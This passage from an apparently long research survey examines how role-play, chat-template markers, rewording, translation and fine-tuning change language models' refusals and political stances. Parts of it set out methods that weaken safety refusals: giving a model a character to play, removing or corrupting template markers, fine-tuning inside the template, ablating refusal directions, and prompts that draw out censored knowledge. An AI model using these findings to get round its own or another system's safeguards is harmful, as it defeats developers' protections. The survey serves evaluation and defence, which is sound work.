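Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's tendencies from those of the character it plays. Qwen sometimes invented personal details for its character, and Grok and GPT sometimes adopted a religious personality. Out-of-character comments don't solve this problem, because the model writes them with the entire role-play still in its input. Khetan and Khetan suggest pairing each scenario with its opposite, such as a right to refuse service on grounds of faith and an obligation to serve regardless of faith. A tester looking for a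 trained position could also assign characters with opposing views. If the model argues for whichever view its character holds, the tester learns little about its training. If it keeps giving the same account of an event whatever the character, training is a more likely cause.

### Roles and safety refusals

Role-play seems to weaken safety refusals much more in some developers' models than in others. An informal test posted on a forum in 2026 found that recent Mistral models refused most harmful requests when asked directly but complied far more often when the prompt gave them a character to play. Even heroic characters had some effect. Models of similar size from other developers hardly changed. Mistral's newest models had improved on direct requests but were no more resistant to role-play, so a test without role-play would have shown only the improvement. The test used 30 requests, enough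 to detect such a large difference but too few to rank the characters.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly contrary result in *Introspective Coupling*, a study of whether a model can learn to explain its own behaviour. For their refusal data, they combined harmless and harmful requests with system prompts that described a role, and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's response changed when they removed the system prompt. Changes to a refusal were "extremely rare", which they attribute to safety training that keeps refusals stable across system prompts.

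The two findings are compatible because the system prompts described the user without asking the model to speak as anyone else. One described the user as working for a children's homework programme, and another as a certified sex education teacher. In the two-speaker formula, such prompts can change how often the assistant refuses, but the probability that the assistant is speaking stays close to one.

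The result also has a narrow scope, because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has few answers that could turn into refusals. Guo and colleagues give no rate, and the direction of the change is unclear. They describe system prompts that turn a response into a refusal, but they label what happens when the prompt is removed, so a change to refusal under those labels would mean that the role had led the model to answer.

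Testing whether a role affected a model's answer requires comparing its answers with and without the role, because the model may be wrong when asked about the effect. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the effect of removing part of its input only 14% to 18% of the time, even with a few worked examples in the prompt.

Training on explanations of the model's earlier behaviour helped. When the model's behaviour changed during that training, its explanations tended to follow the new behaviour, as long as the training also limited how much the behaviour could change. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It was weakest for refusals. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63% of the time for refusals, compared with about 80% on two other tasks. Running the request with and without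 the system prompt is still a more reliable test than the model's explanation.

### How a chat template enters training

A developer usually stores a training conversation as a list of turns, each labelled as system, user or assistant. Before training, software uses the model family's template to combine these turns into one text. Llama's template puts markers around the name of each speaker and another marker at the end of each turn. Gemma's template labels the assistant's turns "model". Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt that describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud.

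The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, then converts each marker into a reserved token that almost never occurs in ordinary text. Finally, training raises the probability of the assistant's response given everything before it. In the earlier notation for fine-tuning, training changes p(y|x), and every x in the training data contains the markers.

All the refusals in the training data therefore follow the same few markers. Both harmful and harmless requests have these markers, so they can't help the model tell the two apart, but they reliably show that the assistant speaks next. Training doesn't require the model to learn to refuse a request when the markers are absent. Without them, the input looks more like an ordinary document, and the assistant is only one of many possible speakers.

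Some of the refusal training still carries over, but how much has to be measured. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small fine-tuned models on harmful requests from HarmBench while removing parts of the template. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully, according to the benchmark's classifier. "Plain headings" means a short introduction followed by the words "Instruction" and "Response" in plain text.

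| Input format | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chat template | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| No markers for the start of the text and end of turns | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| No markers for the speakers | 22% | 18% | 49% |
| Plain headings | 35% | 18% | 34% |
| Request alone | 36% | 15% | 32% |

Llama's rate of harmful answers roughly tripled without the template. Qwen gave harmful answers most often with an incomplete template, so a small formatting error can raise the rate more than leaving the template out. Gemma's rates changed much less. The test used five prompts for each of 320 harmful behaviours. Even if only the 320 behaviours count as independent, the standard error for a rate of 12% is about 1.8 percentage points, too small to explain the increases for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's three-point rise when given the request alone could be chance.

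Without harmless controls, these figures can't show whether the change is specific to refusals. It may partly reflect a different mixture of speakers.

### Further training inside and outside the template

Templates matter again when someone trains a released model further. Budathoki and colleagues mainly studied knowledge distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it to make models that are cheaper to run. The training objective here was

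L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE is small when the student gives the reference answers high probability. L_KD is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. With α set to 0.5, the two terms had equal weight.

The teachers were fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the students were the three models in the table above. The students were trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions and answers. One version of each student was trained on this material in its family's chat template, and another on the same material under plain headings. The next table gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that each model answered before and after distillation.

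| Student | Format in the test | Before distillation | Trained with template | Trained without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Chat template | 27% | 31% | 27% |
| Llama | Plain headings | 35% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma | Chat template | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemma | Plain headings | 20% | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen | Chat template | 36% | 41% | 35% |
| Qwen | Plain headings | 45% | 54% | 58% |

When tested with the chat template, the student models trained without it kept nearly all their refusals. Those trained with it answered more harmful requests, and Gemma's rate of answering them tripled, although nothing in the training material was harmful. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of helpful answers that follow the template's markers weakens the link between those markers and refusal.

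They propose training without the template and then deploying the model with it, while noting that this is unusual and needs more testing. But in their own results under plain headings, students trained without the template answered 13 to 21 percentage points more harmful requests than the original models did. Much of the damage remained in a format that the main tests didn't use. Anyone who runs the weights can choose that format, so the proposal offers limited protection for an open-weight model.

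Students trained without the chat template were also less useful than those trained with it. When tested in the template, they scored about 24 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, while those trained with it scored about 29 or 30. The original models had scored 20 to 22. A simple explanation for both results is that training changes behaviour most in the format it uses, whether the change is good or bad.

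Budathoki and colleagues reject the related explanation that students trained without the template comply less with harmful requests only because they have become worse at following instructions. They point to the Llama student trained without the template, which was less useful than a Llama model fine-tuned with it but gave harmful answers more often on HarmBench (30% compared with 23%). That 30% looks like an outlier, since the same kind of student scored between 12% and 13% with two other versions of the distillation objective.

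Budathoki and colleagues also gave the student and teacher different formats to test which model's chat template causes the increase in harmful answers. With different formats, harmful answers from Llama and Gemma rose by at most 2.3 percentage points on either benchmark. The large increases, 28 points for Llama on HarmBench and 35 for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, came only when both student and teacher used the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's template the main cause, but using both templates has a far larger effect than using either alone.

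Using the template for only some of the examples reduced the damage but did not remove it. Gemma answered 19% of SORRY-Bench requests when none of its training examples had the template, 39% when half did, and 51% when all did. The effect does not depend on having a teacher. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same material raised the share of requests that an original 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered from 12% to 46% with the template, and to 13% without it.

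### Refusal signals inside the students

Budathoki and colleagues then calculated refusal directions, as Du and colleagues had done, and compared the students' directions with those of the original models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 for students trained without the template, but 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after training with it.

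The separation between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also shrank after training with the template, by more than half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. All these measurements used the chat template as input, so they can't show that refusal signals survived in other formats.

To test whether the refusal direction influences refusals, the researchers steered the students' activations on 40 harmful SORRY-Bench requests. They removed the direction from the students trained with the template, expecting them to answer more of the requests. They also added the original model's direction to the students trained without the template, expecting them to answer fewer. The table gives the share of requests answered before and after each change.

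| Student | Direction removed (trained with template) | Direction added (trained without template) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 25% → 62.5% | 7.5% → 0% |
| Qwen | 20% → 55% | 12.5% → 0% |
| Llama | 35% → 20% | 15% → 5% |

Llama's result in the first column goes in the wrong direction, which Budathoki and colleagues attribute to damaged output. After the change, nine of the 40 responses were repetitive or off-topic, compared with one before, and the judge counted such responses as refusals.

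This explains only part of the result. Harmful answers fell from 14 to 8. Even excluding all incoherent responses, the rate fell from 14 of 39 (36%) to 8 of 31 (26%), when removing the direction should have raised it. The sample is too small to establish a real decrease, but it provides no evidence that removing this direction weakens refusals in Llama. The direction may have been a poor estimate, or this student's refusals may also depend on other signals.

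The second column is consistent across the three families, but the intervention included no harmless requests, so the students may simply have refused everything.

### Accidental mismatches on a local machine

People who run a model locally rarely write its chat template themselves. The software usually reads it from a file that comes with the weights, and several things can go wrong:

- An interface meant for continuing plain text sends the question without any template.
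- A converted or compressed copy of the model has an outdated template or none, and the software substitutes a generic one.
- The software adds a start marker to text that already has one.
- The marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, so the model may carry on writing the user's message.
- The tokeniser treats a marker as ordinary characters and splits it into several tokens.
- The developer's default system prompt is missing, or the software adds one of its own.

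Many of these errors leave the answers fluent, so a casual user may never notice them. Yet Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers almost twice as often without the markers for the start of the text and the end of turns. A missing system prompt can also affect a model's answers. In the informal Mistral test, one model often named a fictional murderer among the characters it identified with. It stopped doing so when it ran with the official configuration file, which supplies the developer's system prompt.

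The most direct check is to print the exact sequence of token IDs the model receives and compare it with what the developer's own code produces for the same conversation. Comparing only the text can miss errors, because a reserved marker and the same characters typed by hand can look identical on screen. The comparison should cover conversations with a system prompt, without one, and with several turns, since a template may handle only some of these correctly.

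The output also suggests a template mismatch if the model doesn't stop after its answer, writes the user's next question, or prints pieces of the template's markers. The template may still be wrong if none of these symptoms appear.

A tester can also compare the probability of a fixed response, given a harmless question, in the local setup and the developer's. The same weights and tokens should give the same probability, apart from small rounding differences. If the tokens match but the probabilities clearly differ, the cause is something else, such as compression or a different version of the weights. This check needs no judge model or sampling, and it also works for refusals, with a stock refusal as the fixed response.

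Once the setup is correct, it is worth running the same harmful and harmless requests with the complete template, without the speaker markers, and with the request alone, to see how much the model depends on its format. Dependence is likely unless the developer has trained the model to answer consistently across formats. Removing the template can also change a model's positions in an unexpected direction, as some censored models answer truthfully without one. Published results should include the full text of the template and system prompt, because the model's name doesn't identify either.

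## Rewording and translating questions about political positions

Researchers usually test a model's political positions with a questionnaire written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass, an online test with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The answers place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The four possible answers to each proposition range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Many models won't choose one of the four, and how the tester handles those responses affects the result.

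### Forcing the model to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the Political Compass Test to ten models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, without requiring them to choose an answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one of the four answers 76% of the time, and four models never did. The researchers read 100 of the unusable responses. In 95 the model said that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it set out arguments for both sides, and in only six it refused to answer.

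Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier studies, ten of which got round this by instructing the model to choose. They object that a position the model takes only when forced is weak evidence about the model. The objection is fair when a study makes claims about what ordinary users see. But fine-tuning also produces the disclaimer about having no opinions, and a leaning underneath it can matter when someone uses the model to sort or summarise political texts. Forced and open answers measure different things, and a tester should say which kind a result comes from.

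The researchers then reworded only the opening question, in ten ways, at a temperature of zero. The two models tested, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, always scored in the left-libertarian quarter, but each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". The models' positions changed again when they could answer freely.

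These models are long out of date, but later studies have also found that a model's broad political placement stays stable while its individual answers change.

### Negations, opposites and grammar

Paraphrases alone can't reveal that a model agrees with everything. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) therefore added statements that should reverse the answer. They collected 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. For each statement, they produced three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite that doesn't use "not". They also swapped the order of the answer options and took 30 samples per prompt. They counted a stance as reliable only if it passed every test.

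Larger models passed more often. On the statements that passed, the models favoured environmental protection and the welfare state, but also law and order, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. A single left-right score would have hidden these differences between topics. Because the rule is strict, it describes only a model's firmest positions and leaves out the ones most likely to surprise a user.

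Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used the same statements to test specific grammatical changes on four open-weight models. Four of their rewrites keep the meaning. They make the sentence passive, split it with either "it is … that" or "what … is", or replace a verb with a phrase, such as "make a request for" instead of "request". The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 30 samples per wording. The table gives typical differences in points on that scale, calculated from the published variances.

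| Model | Same wording, asked again | Verb phrase | Passive | "What … is" | "It is … that" | Different statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1–2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The columns for wording compare averages of 30 answers, so chance contributes little to them. Grammar alone can evidently shift an answer by half a point to a full point. The topic of the statement matters more in every model, so the answers mostly reflect the policy. Part of the "it is … that" effect could be a response to meaning, because "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" implies that they should request nothing else. The passive has no such implication, so it is a cleaner test of grammar.

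Negations and opposites caused the most flips. A flip here means that the model failed to reverse its answer, for instance by agreeing both that organisers should be able to ask for a certificate and that they should not. Each model's highest flip rate for any rewrite was between 14% and 27%. The larger model in each family flipped less often, but Huang and colleagues counted only pairs in which both versions got a clear answer. Gemma 3 12B leaned clearly one way in slightly more than half of cases, and the 4B model in nearly all. The count therefore left out the larger model's most hesitant answers, which might have flipped most easily.

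Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the change occurs. They copied internal values from the model's processing of the original statement into its processing of the rewritten one, as Du and colleagues had done with true and false sentences. Replacing the output of a middle or late layer, just before the answer, largely restored the original rating. By that point the layer's output already summarises most of what the model has computed, so the experiment shows a place the altered judgement passes through but, as they acknowledge, not where the wording first altered it.

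### How many flips chance can produce

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them outside Western party politics, such as Kashmir, Tibet and the 2017 blockade of Qatar. They worded each question three ways. Every model switched sides on at least one issue. Mistral 7B did so on 11, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so on one each. Models switched sides in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (19%), and eight of the nine models did so on Kashmir.

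These figures look like evidence that wording changes positions, but the design can't establish it. The researchers took one response per wording at a temperature of 0.9. Suppose a model takes its usual side with probability p, whatever the wording. Three answers then fail to agree with probability

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

At p = 0.93 this is 20%, so a set of models whose answers didn't depend on the wording could produce about as many splits as the study found. A p of 0.81 would be enough to produce even Mistral's 11 out of 24. Scoring errors add to the count. A human check found two wrong labels in 60, and at that rate about one in ten sets of three answers would contain a mistake. Asking the same wording three times would have provided the missing baseline.

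The study also tried four stronger interventions: an argument for the other side, arguments for both sides, a reversed question, and translation. In 118 of the 216 combinations, the majority answer stayed the same under every intervention that applied. A change after an argument isn't necessarily a fault, because arguments are supposed to change minds. For example, GPT-5 first said that demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, then said the opposite after a brief counterargument. Historians disagree about the causes, so one could see the reversal as either weakness or open-mindedness.

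At least one of the reversed questions in Alali and colleagues' study is not the opposite of the original. They paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis and treated the two answers as opposite stances, but a model can say yes to both without contradicting itself.

### Arguments against a stated view

In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether models abandon a view when someone argues against it. Their 90 items cover facts, ethics, safety, social norms and the model's description of itself. In one item, the model first says whether a stable commitment to avoiding harm is reasonable. In a separate conversation, a user cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that such commitments are stories told after the event, and asks if this changes the model's position. The items are philosophical rather than party-political,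 but users could challenge a trained political position in the same way.

With one answer per item at temperature zero, the models gave way at least partly in 23% (Nemotron 3 Super) to 87% (Ministral 8B) of cases. Four of the models also received two paraphrases of each challenge, and all three wordings led to the same result for only 57% to 65% of items. If the result had depended only on each model's overall rate of giving way, that figure would have been 32% to 46%, so the subject of the challenge clearly matters too.

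Scoring errors make the disagreements harder to interpret. The judge model and a human agreed on whether the model had held its position in 78% of responses, and two humans agreed in 70%. If the judge mislabelled 22% of responses at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get three matching labels only 48% of the time. The real errors must be rarer than that or tend to repeat across wordings, but they could still account for much of the inconsistency. Most of the disputed cases were partial concessions, so it would help to use separate labels for hedging and for changing sides, as Au and Noronha suggest.

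A model's resistance to one challenge also predicted little about its resistance to the next. After a second argument and a request to reconsider, the rate at which Nemotron gave way rose from 24% to 43%, while Mistral Small 3.1's fell from 66% to 21%. As with the longer role-play in *PoliticsBench*, testing only one exchange gives an incomplete picture.

### Asking in another language

A model should keep the same position when a question is translated, even though every word changes. But translation also makes different parts of the training text relevant, and Greek and Turkish writers, for example, tend to describe the same dispute differently. When Alali and colleagues asked about disputes between countries with different languages, the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 37% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and with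 Turkey when asked in Turkish. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because the number of samples was small.

In March 2026, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) still described the evidence on language and political bias as sparse. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) have since treated differences between languages as established and tested how well they survive other changes. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, four times each. Lower scores are further left on the economic scale and more libertarian on the social one.

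| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −3.9 | −3.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 | −5.3 | −6.7 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 | −6.1 | −6.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 | −5.3 | −6.6 | −7.4 |

Only GPT-3.5 in French fell outside the left-libertarian quadrant. The order of the models was much less stable. Four or five of the ten possible pairs swapped places when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, so their swaps mean little, but a claim that one model is further left than another still needs to specify the language.

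Bad translations could have caused the differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated the English questionnaire by machine. Of the 13 clearest shifts, 12 remained. They then reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back, which changed the results more. GPT-3.5's economic shift of 2.1 points between English and Spanish disappeared, and Qwen-2.5, which had shown no such shift, now came out 1.5 points further left in Spanish than in English.

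Much of that change probably came from the English scores. Rewording alone moved four models' English economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, similar in size to most of the differences between languages. A study that compares one English wording with one French wording can therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language. With a different political questionnaire, differences between languages remained, but some appeared in other models or were in the opposite direction.

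Weeber and colleagues (2026), whose work Levy Yeyati and colleagues summarise, found hardly any differences across five Western European languages. They used the 239 voting advice statements and kept only the six models, out of fifteen, that passed their robustness tests. That selection may have removed models that are sensitive to language as well as to wording. The researchers also trained models towards political positions using only English examples, and the models' answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. Trained positions can therefore carry over to languages absent from the training examples, at least closely related ones.

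### Refusals in Chinese and English

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found that refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and American models than between languages within a model. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 conversations each. The questions came from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English.

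About 22% of DeepSeek's responses in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu compare languages to test a rival explanation for refusals. Chinese censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet, so a model might refuse because it was trained on what was left. If that were the main cause, the language of the question should affect refusals more than it does. This evidence against the rival explanation is suggestive but incomplete, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its answers in English. The scoring also complicates the comparison, because Pan and Xu detected refusals with keywords and a length limit, and a keyword list may catch a larger share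 of refusals in one language than in the other.

They also compared the groups on 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap was much smaller. A general lack of ability or a different market therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, though it is only one model.

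Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Even if regulation did cause them, it may have done so without fine-tuning. According to the regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources, and other companies improved the software that blocks sensitive content. Pan and Xu counted an empty reply as a refusal, so a filter that returned empty replies would have raised a model's refusal rate without any change to its weights.

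Researchers found that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also lean towards Beijing's account when the question is in Chinese, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune. Osmonbekov also describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in AI training data and linked it to models' answers. Pretraining can therefore bias a model's answers in one language even if the developer never decided to promote that position.

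### Comparing base and fine-tuned models

Comparing a model's base and chat versions is a more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. In May 2026, researchers did this for seven open-weight models from seven developers. The models had to choose between paired scenarios involving 28 pairs of countries, in English, French and Chinese. In six of the seven models, the chat version had shifted towards the developer's own country or region. If each model had been equally likely to shift towards or away from it, six or more would have shifted towards it about 6% of the time.

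The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose probability of favouring China rose from 46%, which is not distinguishable from even odds, to 95% (log-odds of −0.15 and 2.91). The chat model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when the question was in French, where its log-odds of favouring France were 1.91 higher than in English.

Both versions of a model share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why they differ. The difference is good evidence that something in the later training produced the favouritism. Mistral's results also complicate Alali and colleagues' view that language effects point to pretraining text, because the model's preference appeared only after fine-tuning and still depended on the language.

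The comparison can't show which part of the later training caused the shift, or whether anyone intended it. A developer might reward patriotic answers deliberately, or it might get a similar shift by accident if it hires raters mostly from its own country or uses example conversations that mention local companies and institutions more often. The shift could still have its origins in pretraining, because the formula for reward training implies that fine-tuning can amplify a way of talking about France that the base model already had in French but seldom used.

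The base model's even score is also open to doubt, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and if it picks answers almost at random, any leaning will be hard to detect. The text around the question can also differ between the versions, and the mention of Alibaba Cloud in Qwen2.5's default system prompt might by itself make China-friendly answers more likely. A tester can check for these prompt effects by running both versions on identical plain text, and then the chat version with and without its usual system prompt.

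Proving cause requires an intervention, such as fine-tuning several copies of one base model on data that differ in one respect and comparing the results in each language. Weeber and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with English-only training, which moved positions almost equally in every language. A preference that appears only in French must therefore have a more specific source than general political training in English.

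### Three explanations for a flip

A model whose answer changes when someone rewords the question may have no settled position. It may instead have a definite response to each wording, but the responses conflict. Or its position may not have changed, and the measurement is at fault.

Repeated sampling separates the first two. Suppose a tester asks two models whether they agree or disagree with a proposition, using five wordings and repeating each wording 30 times. The table shows invented counts of "agree" for each model.

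| Model | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No settled position | 18 | 17 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Position tied to phrasing | 29 | 28 | 1 | 30 | 2 |

With one response per wording, both models would almost certainly flip and look alike, but the difference between them is obvious with 30. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a rewording that moves the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49% then switches the answer, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

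A tester who finds the second pattern should look at what the deviating wordings have in common. If they are all negations, the model probably tends to agree with whatever it reads. If they are all in one language, or all use a government's preferred term, the position depends on that language or term. Running the same wordings on the base model shows whether fine-tuning created that dependence.

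Measurement errors can falsely suggest either pattern. Random scoring errors make a firm position look unsettled, and a judge that misreads every double negative makes it look tied to phrasing, so it is best to check the measurement first. People who can't see which wording produced each response should read a sample of responses and say which side each one takes. The tester should also reverse the order of the answer options, have a second translator work from the original, and compare forced choices with open answers. If readers find the same view in responses that the scorer labelled as opposites, the apparent change in position is a scoring error.

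### Positions that stayed the same

Most positions in these studies survived most changes. In Alali and colleagues' study, 174 of the 216 combinations gave the same answer in all three wordings, despite the high temperature. All nine models answered that the Palestinians are oppressed and that the blockade of Qatar was unjustified, and no intervention changed any model's majority answer to either question. A habit of agreeing can't explain both answers, because one is a yes and the other a no. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, models' answers to individual propositions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 between the official and reworded questionnaires.

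DeepSeek was the only one of the nine models that defended the Chinese government on all five questions about China. On four of them it did so in every wording, and its positions on Tibet and the South China Sea survived every intervention. Its answer on human rights in Xinjiang changed under two of the four interventions. A stable answer shared by models from developers in several countries more likely comes from a common source, such as pretraining text, while one given by a single developer's model more likely comes from that developer's choice of data or training. We can't tell from stability alone which of those two is responsible, or whether the model still retains the account it leaves out.

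Three matching answers are weak evidence of a firm position, since a model that takes a side only 80% of the time will give three identical answers 52% of the time. Thirty matching answers in each of several wordings, along with the opposite answer when the question is negated, are much stronger evidence.

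## Checking whether the suppressed knowledge is still there

A model that always denies an event may still have an accurate account of it in its weights, may have lost that account during fine-tuning, or may never have had one. The difference matters to a developer who wants to correct the model, because missing knowledge has to be taught rather than just elicited. It also matters to anyone who relies on a refusal, since a wording that nobody tested may bring out any knowledge that remains.

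Six kinds of evidence help show whether a model still has the suppressed knowledge. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are occasional correct answers, the base model's answers, the probabilities the model assigns to true and false statements, its judgement of its own answers, readings of its internal values, and the return of the facts after training on unrelated material. This ranking assumes that the tests are well designed. A few correct answers with specific details are better evidence than a poor reading of internal values.

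### Occasional correct answers

A correct answer is evidence of knowledge only if the model was unlikely to guess it. A model without the relevant knowledge can still be right half the time about whether soldiers fired on the crowd in June 1989, but it has almost no chance of guessing that China detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 over a manifesto called Charter 08.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the study that reported Qwen's inconsistent answers about June 1989, uses 90 test questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues collected more than 1,500 reference facts for these questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini, an American model without this censorship, answer each question 20 times, then kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a second American model judged correct.

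They then asked the Chinese models each question ten times at a temperature of 1. A judge model checked whether each response mentioned a fact, left it out or contradicted it. A fact counted as recovered if the ten responses mentioned it more often than they contradicted it. In normal use, Qwen3-32B recovered 69% of the facts and contradicted 22%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking recovered 26.5% and contradicted 44%.

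These rates depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 960, had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 with the lowest accuracy scores, including ten for tuning their methods. False answers scored 0, refusals 50 and correct answers 100, so questions that the model always refused tended to drop out. The researchers say they preferred questions that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes correctly. But that variation is itself a sign of suppressed knowledge. The model is more likely to lack knowledge of a subject if it never gives a correct answer about it. The results may therefore not apply to censored subjects in general.

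Changing the text around the question brought out many more facts. The table gives the share of facts recovered, with the share contradicted in brackets. In the third column, the model continued plain text without a chat template. In the fourth, the prompt began with 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions.

| Model | Normal use | No chat template | 16 earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
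| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% (43.8%) | 60.9% (22.1%) | 49.7% (37.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% (22.2%) | 85.1% (7.5%) | 85.9% (8.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% (24.8%) | 86.7% (2.0%) | 92.0% (3.6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% (30.8%) | 91.7% (2.2%) | 87.4% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% (32.2%) | 80.5% (7.2%) | 67.2% (20.1%) |

Neither method supplied the facts, so the models must have had most of them already. Completions without a template were longer, which gave the models more chances to mention a fact, but length can't explain why contradictions fell as well. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the template, because the plain text also presented the answer as coming from an unbiased speaker. Replacing the 16 earlier answers with random chat responses also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more truthful, so the original answers didn't work mainly by setting an example of honesty.

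Another method, having the model continue the user's turn instead of the assistant's, lowered the share of facts recovered to 54% for Qwen3-32B and 18% for the smaller model. A tester who used only that method would have badly underestimated what both models knew.

### The base model and the stages after it

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows whether pretraining supplied a fact. If the base model can complete a sentence about Liu Xiaobo's arrest with the name of the manifesto, a gap in the pretraining text can't explain the fine-tuned model's failure to name it. Fine-tuning might have hidden the fact or damaged it. Some developers also publish intermediate versions of a model, which helps to narrow this down.

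Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models, including several such series. They took 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and measured how close each model came to the average answer of the people surveyed. If ŷ is the model's answer, y is the survey average, and the answer scale runs from y_min to y_max, then

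score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min)

They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. The table gives OLMo-3-32B's results on these questions when prompted to answer as a citizen of the country.

| Version | Refusals | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
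| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled from supervised fine-tuning onwards, while the score on answered questions rose and then levelled off. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that training stops models from giving accurate answers without erasing the knowledge behind them, and call this the "alignment veto".

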